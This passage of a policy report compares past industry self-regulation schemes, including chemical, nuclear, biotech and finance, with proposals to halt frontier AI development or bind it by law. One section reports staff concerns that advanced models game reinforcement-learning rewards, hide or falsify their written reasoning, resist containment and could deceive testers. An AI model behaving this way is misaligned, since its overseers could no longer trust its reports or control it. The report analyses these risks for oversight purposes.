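Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the programme did better on accidents than on pollution because companies gain more from preventing accidents. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can often prevent one by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution takes expensive equipment and may save the company nothing. By the same logic, AI developers would need little pressure to stop hackers from stealing their models, but a lot of pressure to delay a profitable release.

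### What outside certification changed

Critics had blamed the programme's failures partly on the lack of outside checks. From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor. Researchers used this new requirement to test the critics' explanation, comparing the change at members' plants with the change at other chemical plants over the same years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Studies like these can miss a small benefit, particularly for rare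 events such as accidents, but certification clearly did not greatly improve the programme's results.

A likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company has the management system the programme calls for, and a company can have an excellent system for pursuing modest goals. The auditors that AI companies are hiring under the White House accord will have the same problem if they check each company against standards it wrote for itself.

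The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo outside audits. Without figures for non-members over the same years, nobody can tell how much of that reduction the programme caused.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

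On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The owners of other reactors realised that the public would judge them all by the worst operator, and a presidential commission told them to set and police their own standards. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which includes a chapter by INPO, lists 22 members, about 375 staff and an annual budget of about $110 million. That budget is more than 35 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue.

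The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO for its 2011 report, because it wanted a model for oil companies. It describes how an inspection worked at the time:

1. INPO assembled about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit.
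2. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where it also watched operators handle simulated emergencies.
3. After a week or two of writing and review, INPO graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
4. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
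5. The utilities' insurer looked at the grades and charged better plants lower premiums.

About 40% of plants got a grade of 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. INPO has since replaced some full inspections with lighter visits so that it can spend more time on weak plants, but it still grades each site and visits it about every two years.

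INPO keeps the grades secret from people outside the industry. It argues that staff would not speak frankly to inspectors if their words might end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The drawback is that someone living near a plant can't find out that it got a 4.

INPO also has to compete for evaluators with the companies they evaluate. It matches the industry's salaries, which a government agency could not do, and the inspectors on loan return to their employers anyway. A borrowed inspector may be reluctant to offend a future colleague, but also has a strong interest in preventing an accident that would hurt every utility.

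INPO membership is hard to give up because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, expects any utility that leaves to arrange equally good oversight, and none has ever tried. Utilities also share the cost of a disaster under the Price-Anderson Act, which makes the owners of all the other reactors contribute if damage to the public from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation who admires INPO, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks Three Mile Island made the owners realize this.

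The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO's work with its power to close a plant. INPO expects utilities to report their own violations to the NRC, and makes sure the NRC finds out if they don't. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the two work together. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. For more than two years, further inspections, meetings and letters failed to make the owner fix them, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

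### Whether INPO made reactors safer

US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the oil spill commission reports that the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. No US power reactor has melted down since 1979.

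These trends are consistent with INPO having worked, but they don't prove it. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note this problem for schemes in concentrated industries generally. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience. Time spent running is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a cautious operator may shut down more often than a reckless one.

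Some critics doubt that oversight improved much. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the NRC had left some high-priority safety issues unresolved for nearly 20 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too leniently. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors from both bodies had missed the damage for years.

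INPO probably improved safety, because it put expert inspectors in every plant and gave chief executives strong personal and financial reasons to listen to them. King and Lenox, who accept that it succeeded, point to conditions that chemical companies lacked. INPO had few members, the NRC could punish a company that ignored its peers, and regulation limited competition between members, so a utility in Georgia could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant in Ohio without losing customers.

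The oil spill commission recommended a safety institute for oil companies, but warned against simply copying INPO, the nuclear industry's institute. Oil companies were more varied than nuclear operators and used many different technologies. They also feared that inspectors would pass secrets to competitors and that cooperation would bring antitrust claims. AI developers may be less varied than oil companies, but they have the other problems, and their technology changes much faster than reactor technology.

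### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Geneticists went further than any of these companies and stopped some of their own work. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and spread.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, and several signatories worked in the field themselves. Berg later recalled that all scientists observed the moratorium.

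Scientists' voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain banned. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines. Institutions that broke them could lose their grants. NIH relaxed the guidelines as years of experiments produced none of the feared accidents.

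Circumstances made this restraint unusually easy. The pause covered a small part of biology, the planned conference gave it an obvious end, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Most of the scientists involved also depended on a few public funders who could enforce the rules. Restraint became harder once genetic engineering looked profitable. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing others to clone the insulin gene, broke the NIH guidelines by using a DNA carrier that the agency had not yet certified.

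Frontier AI is already in that later stage. A pause agreed between developers would stop work on products worth billions of dollars, and no funder could withhold money from a company that refused to take part.

### Screening DNA orders and sharing warnings

Several companies that make DNA to order formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Members check ordered sequences against a database of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. They also check who the customers are, and refuse or investigate suspicious orders. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

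High coverage gives limited protection, because someone planning an attack needs only one careless supplier. Researchers at MIT tested the screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them, including consortium members. Screening also costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less. An AI consortium would have similar trouble preventing misuse.

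Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. When a member finds a terrorist video, its software calculates a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and adds it to a shared database. Other members can then look for matching files on their own services without sharing the video itself. After a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, members shared hashes of more than 800 versions of the footage.

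Each company still decides for itself what to remove. Users defeat some fingerprints by editing a video, which is why one attack needed so many. Outsiders can't inspect the database, so they can't tell how often it includes journalism or evidence of war crimes by mistake. The number of fingerprints is easy to publish, but it is weak evidence of whether fewer people are seeing terrorist material or joining terrorist groups.

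Banks, power companies and firms in other industries exchange warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres, which the US government began encouraging in 1998. A bank that detects an attack can send the others the attacker's internet addresses and samples of the malicious software. It adds a colour-coded label to each message to show how widely it may be shared. A red label limits the message to named recipients, and the least restrictive label permits publication. The Frontier Model Forum could use the same labels for its own warnings.

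The evidence that these centres prevent attacks is mostly anecdotal. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators in a related federal scheme had fallen by 93% in two years, mainly because one large contributor had stopped taking part. The Forum has only six members, so its exchange could suffer as badly if one company left.

### FINRA

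The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for the planned AI standards body, has far more power than any of these sharing groups. It took its present form in 2007, but brokers have regulated themselves under federal law since the late 1930s. FINRA examines more than 3,000 firms, writes rules for them, fines those that break the rules and can ban individuals from the industry. The firms pay for it, but most brokers that deal with the public must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

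FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which let the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru study misconduct among US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again.

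The study shows that a body with legal powers and mandatory membership can leave many known offenders at work. But outsiders could find this out only because FINRA opened its records, which neither INPO nor the Frontier Model Forum has done. The study can't show how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA.

From 2004 the SEC ran a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess much of their own risk. The banks badly underestimated the danger of mortgage investments, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". An AI standards body funded by its industry, as FINRA is, but without FINRA's compulsory membership or government supervision, could turn out more like that programme than like FINRA.

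### The conditions for success

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) attributes INPO's success partly to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of regulation. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King adds impartial checks and a forum where members can change the rules. The table compares the cases on five such conditions.

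| Case | Shared fate | Few members | Sanctions | Outside checks | State ready to step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes, through reputation | No, about 160 firms | Expulsion, unused in its first decade | None required | Partly |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | Yes | No | Loss of certificate or membership | Yes, mainly of management systems | Partly |
| INPO | Yes, through reputation and insurance | Yes, 22 | Peer pressure, higher premiums, suspension | Yes, by the insurer and the NRC | Yes |
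| Recombinant DNA | Yes, through public trust and funding | Yes, a small research field | None at first, then loss of grants | From 1976 | Yes |
| Gene synthesis consortium | Partly | Dozens | Loss of membership | Few | Weakly |
| Counter-terrorism forum | Partly | Dozens | Loss of membership | Few | Yes, especially in the EU |
| Cybersecurity centres | Partly, through common attackers | Often no | Loss of access | Few | Varies by industry |
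| FINRA | Partly | No, more than 3,000 firms | Fines and bans | Yes, by the SEC | Yes |
| Frontier AI developers | Partly | Yes | Almost none | Just beginning | Partly |

AI developers clearly meet the condition of having few members. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, few enough for their chief executives to meet as a group, as the utilities' do. But INPO includes every US reactor owner, while the AI companies haven't yet brought in all their American rivals, let alone the Chinese ones. The nuclear industry offers some encouragement, because two Chinese power companies belong to the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators. INPO runs the centre, and utilities inspect one another's plants through the association. But US export controls have limited what INPO can share abroad in recent years, and they would probably restrict AI companies more.

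AI developers only partly share the consequences of one another's accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole industry, which gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But after a smaller accident, an AI company could gain customers from the rival responsible. Reactor owners could not do this in 1979, because most households had to buy electricity from their local utility.

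Insurers also can't yet require AI developers to join a consortium the way the utilities' insurer does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that existing policies leave catastrophic AI risks largely uninsured, and that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* recommends making catastrophe insurance compulsory for developers, which could give insurers that power.

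AI companies' joint arrangements are closer to the early Responsible Care programme than to INPO on sanctions, because none has a stated penalty for a member that skimps on safety.

Outside evaluators are already embedded at Anthropic, and outside auditors are due at six companies, but the companies choose them and can dismiss them. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines ways to govern AI models while they are in use, rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest of four arrangements. It finds three measures unworkable there because each needs a trusted outsider to confirm the result, but it accepts that a consortium with accredited laboratories and independent auditors could do better. The record of Responsible Care suggests that these auditors would also need demanding targets to check companies against.

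The largest gap is that no US agency licenses frontier AI developers as the NRC licenses reactors. California's fines are trivial for these companies. If inspectors from an AI consortium found the equivalent of operators asleep in the control room, they could warn the company and tell its rivals, but they couldn't force it to act.

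## Proposals to halt development, compared with a consortium

Most supporters of a halt want governments to be able to force developers to stop. In its March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause voluntarily and governments to impose a moratorium if they didn't. The institute also organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

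Two bills followed in the US Congress in 2026. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented one that would stop the construction of data centres. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarised the other, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI for a time.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would have to stop | Enforcement | What would end it |
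|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI developers | A government moratorium, if companies didn't act quickly | The end of the period |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | No fixed length | Not specified | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| MIRI's treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | Every country that joins, with pressure on the rest | Inspections, sanctions, then action to disrupt a project | A long record of solving safety problems, and strong controls on misuse |
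| Data centre bill | Construction of new data centres | No fixed length | Builders in the US | Federal law | A law that protects the public from AI |
| Superintelligence bill | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | Permanent for superintelligence | Anyone in the US | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" | For other advanced AI, a working regulator with rules |

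### From open letters to a treaty

The 2023 letter asked developers to spend the pause writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. This was close to asking for a safety consortium, except that the members would have stopped training first. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). No developer paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. That month, four developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, which took on some of the joint work without the pause.

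The 2025 statement replaced the fixed period with two conditions. It calls for superintelligence to remain prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute has collected 71,390 signatures for the statement. Five Nobel laureates have signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people in the organisers' own polling agreed with the statement and 5% preferred the status quo.

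The proposal's brevity probably helped to attract people who agree on little else, but it leaves open who would impose the ban and decide that scientists had reached a consensus. It also gives no way to tell which training runs to stop, because developers find out what a model can do only after training it.

MIRI's treaty avoids that last problem by limiting the size of training runs. It would work in four steps:

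1. Governments find existing AI chips, using supply records, electricity consumption, inspections and intelligence, and track new ones as factories make them. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
2. Developers may train freely below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they need approval and may use only approved methods. Above 10²⁴ they may not train at all.
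3. Governments prohibit research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or violations harder to detect. They check by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers.
4. If a country or company breaks the rules, the others begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and can go on to disrupt the project by other means.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A project small enough to escape monitoring could therefore exceed the lower training limit but would struggle to exceed the upper one, unless it linked several hidden sites. The upper limit is strict enough to prevent anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use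 the existing model.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it because better training methods would otherwise undermine any fixed limit on training. They estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a permitted training run in five years would match one that takes 243 times as many operations today.

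### What the American bills would do

The data centre bill introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026 would stop construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. Developers could keep training on the chips they already have, so the bill would be a poor way to halt AI development. But it would give companies that need more data centres a strong reason to support AI legislation.

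Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the superintelligence bill on 23 September. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

That condition depends on the government's progress, not on that of safety research. A president who wanted faster AI could fill the posts quickly and adopt weak rules, while one who disliked the new department could leave posts empty and keep the industry paused for years. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,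 Sanders* (2026).

The permanent ban could cover more than its name suggests. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some models on sale in 2026 might already qualify, depending on whether they are compared with an average person or an expert. Stan describes the bill's own definition as AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, which is narrower but still leaves open which humans are meant. According to Roll Call, the ban also covers systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans.

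The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), though several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same danger, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

### Why some people would rather stop than cooperate

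A consortium's members profit from the work they are supposed to restrain. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. The pressure extends well beyond the companies, since Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. That is a reason to doubt both that companies would slow down voluntarily and that Congress would pass a halt, which would hurt voters' savings and pensions.

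Supporters of a halt also distrust promises that companies can rewrite. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office lists earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and accuses all three of taking no meaningful steps to honour them. The accusation is slightly overstated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own training, and Anthropic later delayed a training run, though each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

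A slower race also helps only if safety research catches up in the time gained. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people described the debates inside the companies and said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests.

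They gave two technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and stronger models get better at earning the reward by cheating. The second is that researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

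Some employees think researchers can fix these problems, and others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. All of Mills's sources on the internal debates are anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the models, so the article is better evidence that staff are alarmed than of how dangerous the models are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

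Employees have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers, but as Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model can escape control without being sold.

A consortium that pauses when a model fails a test would struggle to deal with a model that deceives its testers. Scher and colleagues wouldn't wait for a failed test, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They want a halt to begin before anyone has trained a model with such an ability, since inspectors would otherwise have to control how people use it as well as what they train. If the employees are right, companies may already be running such models internally, and a halt on training alone would not stop their use.

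### Whether cooperation makes the race respectable

A consortium's audits and joint statements could persuade the public that the danger is under control while its members continue developing AI at nearly the same speed. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, has a similar worry about safety staff. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged them to resign. He argues that their work doesn't slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the companies admit the danger is catastrophic but offer no convincing technical solution.

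Bengio accepts that people have real reasons to stay at AI companies, including better information and more resources than outsiders. The companies might also become more dangerous if these people left. Suppose a company employs 5,000 people, of whom 250 work on safety. If half of the safety staff resign, the company loses 2.5% of its workforce and half of its safety research, and development hardly slows. Resignations therefore reduce the danger only if they change a company's policy or if the people who leave do more good elsewhere.

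People who leave frontier developers could strengthen the outside evaluators on whom a consortium depends. Benton, for example, left Anthropic to join METR, which needs people who know how those developers work. Others could join LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Bengio is recruiting for it as well as protesting, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

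### What the extra time would be for

Amodei objected to the 2023 letter because he thought nobody could make good use of the extra time. He writes that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2026 he supports slowing down because he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In November, however, he still called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable".

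The 2023 signatories proposed that developers write shared safety rules and have outsiders audit them. Developers didn't need stronger models to do this, but more than three years later they were still planning the standards body that would write such rules.

Supporters of a halt can also agree with Amodei that researchers still have much to learn from current models, but conclude that they can spend years studying these models without building stronger ones. Amodei could reply that each generation fails in new ways that researchers discover only by building it. But his comparison with bacteria would then weaken the case for pacing too. Researchers may learn little about superintelligence from the models of 2026 if studying the models of 2023 didn't teach them much about today's.

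The disagreement is largely about how well lessons from one generation of models carry over to later ones. If they carry over well, safety research loses very little from a halt. If they carry over only to the next, slightly stronger generation, researchers have to learn in small steps, and pacing makes sense as long as no single step is catastrophic.

Many hope to escape this problem by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because an AI system may not be able to solve the problem until it is already out of control.

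### What a halt would cost

Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A long halt would delay such cures, and people they could have saved would die.

A rough calculation shows that whether a halt saves lives overall depends on the risk of extinction. Suppose stronger AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, so a 20-year halt would result in 200 million deaths. If the halt cuts the chance of human extinction from 10% to 5%, it saves an expected 400 million of the 8 billion people alive. If it cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it saves an expected 40 million, far fewer than the 200 million who die because of the delay. The 10 million is a guess, and the calculation leaves out future generations. Including them would weigh heavily against accepting any risk of extinction.

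A halt would preserve some of AI's benefits. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and Casar says the superintelligence bill would leave room for medical breakthroughs. Developers have also barely begun to use their existing models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

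The treaty would also take away some freedom, because governments would track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues think that continuing development is worse for freedom, since a successful race could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Their comparison is weaker if superintelligence is not near, because the public would then accept the surveillance for little benefit.

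### Rivals who carry on

Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country would catch up in perhaps two years if only the United States and China stopped. The superintelligence bill directs the US government to seek an international ban, but companies would have to stop before the government secured one. Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry object to this.

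President Trump is a more immediate obstacle. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins".

Bengio rejects the argument that the United States can't halt because China would pull ahead. He thinks neither country is prepared to build advanced AI safely, and an American system that escapes control would be no better for Americans than a Chinese one. This answers the objection if the main danger is loss of control. But if a rival could control its system, finishing second might be disastrous, and a government that believes this won't stop without proof that its rival has stopped too.

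Bengio also recalls that in 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic weapons under international control. The plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Countries later agreed to restrict the testing and spread of nuclear weapons, but by then several of them had the bomb.

Some company leaders are more open to a halt if it includes their rivals. Sanders's office cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A month later, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Neither leader has to act on his statement while that condition can't be met, but the statements would make it awkward for either company to oppose a treaty that met it.

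### Ending a halt

The longer a halt lasts, the more abruptly AI may advance when it ends, and a halt that covers only training sets up a dangerous jump. Suppose developers stop training for three years while the number of chips doubles and training methods become three times as efficient each year. They would resume with 8 times as many chips and methods 27 times as efficient, which together amount to 216 times as much effective computing power. A ban on research like the one in MIRI's treaty would prevent the gain in efficiency, leaving only the factor of 8 from chips, and a moratorium on data centres would reduce that as well.

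Someone also has to decide when it is safe to resume. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Many of them would have to change their minds before anyone could claim the consensus that the 2025 statement requires. Even if researchers solved many problems in existing models, they might still disagree about whether their methods would work on a superintelligence, because nobody would have been allowed to build one.

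Governments may not be able to wait for agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders could one day have to either accept the risk of a secret project abroad or take the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. They still think even a five-year halt might substantially reduce the danger. To end the halt in an orderly way, they suggest a cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor, so the strictest of these proposals might eventually create something like a consortium.

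### Binding law as a third route

A law can compel companies to take precautions without stopping development. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI accepts mandatory government tests before release but would let the developer decide whether to release. Large developers would also have to undergo a yearly outside audit, report serious incidents, secure their model weights and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI asks for legal certainty when companies share threat reports, tests and lessons from incidents, but doesn't ask for permission for them to slow down together.

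The same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules modelled on those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for cyber and biological dangers, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei added that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and might then need tougher measures.

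Politico published a weaker bill on 16 October, which Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. It would be very hard to prove imminent risk if the model hid what it could do. Six weeks later, Amodei was publicly calling for licensed evaluators and for the power to block training as well as release.

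Both OpenAI's blueprint and the leaked bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said the bill's wording on this was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Companies can reasonably want one set of rules, but if Congress replaces state laws with weaker federal ones, binding law could leave the public less protected than before.

Congress has stricter options, such as S. 2938, a Senate bill introduced in 2025. It would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI without complying with a federal evaluation programme, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. A developer that ignored it for 90 days would owe at least $90 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, October 2026) describes an open letter in which scientists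 ask for an international regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public.

| | Safety consortium | Halt | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | Nothing, unless members agree to pause specified work | Frontier training and, in MIRI's treaty, the research behind it | OpenAI's blueprint: nothing, though release may wait for a test. Anthropic's leaked bill: models that a court agrees are an imminent danger |
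| **Who is bound** | Companies that join | Everyone in the countries that adopt it | Frontier developers under that country's law |
| **What must be verified** | Whatever members have promised, from sharing warnings to limiting research | That nobody is training a forbidden model, even at a secret site | That developers have completed tests and audits and reported incidents |
| **Legal obstacles** | Competition law, above all for an agreed slowdown | An act of Congress, or a two-thirds vote in the Senate for a treaty; possible free-speech challenges to limits on research | An act of Congress; disputes over state laws |
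| **Cost if the danger is overrated** | Some delay, and rules that may favour large companies | Years of lost medical and economic progress, and intrusive monitoring | Some delay and the cost of compliance, which fall hardest on smaller developers |
| **Cost if the danger is underrated** | Members keep building until a test fails, and outsiders keep building anyway | Low if everyone complies; high if a secret project continues or the halt ends too soon | Dangerous training may continue inside companies, and officials may act too late |

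### Whether a consortium replaces, prepares or delays a halt

A consortium can replace a halt for some dangers. Shared warnings and common safeguards may be enough against criminals who use chatbots to attack computer networks, at least until downloadable models are as capable as the members' own. But to address the danger that training itself could produce a system nobody can control, the members and every serious rival would have to agree to stop training, which would amount to a halt with weaker enforcement.

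A consortium could do much of the groundwork for a halt. Governments that wanted to stop frontier training would need inspectors who know how developers work, agreed ways to count computing power and a definition of forbidden research. Embedded evaluators and published accounts of chip use would help with all of these. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries. But a group of companies can't search for hidden chips in other countries or impose sanctions, so governments would have to build the hardest parts.

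Voluntary work can lead to binding rules. It was easier for California legislators to require safety frameworks in SB 53 because developers were already publishing them.

The 2023 letter asked for a government moratorium if companies wouldn't pause, but it was followed by an industry forum and a set of voluntary promises. In September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the president and six companies signed an accord with no legal penalties. Congress might have done nothing anyway, so these events don't prove that cooperation displaced legislation, but they show how easily a government that doesn't want to regulate can point to voluntary promises instead. Casar objects that letting companies commit themselves according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

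Hidden projects need fewer chips every year, so delaying a halt makes it harder to enforce. Consortium members could lessen this problem by announcing in advance which test results, or how many broken promises, would lead them to ask governments to stop all AI developers. They could also support a law that takes effect automatically if their own rules fail. Companies that wanted to postpone a halt would have much more reason to refuse these steps than companies that saw the consortium as preparation for one.
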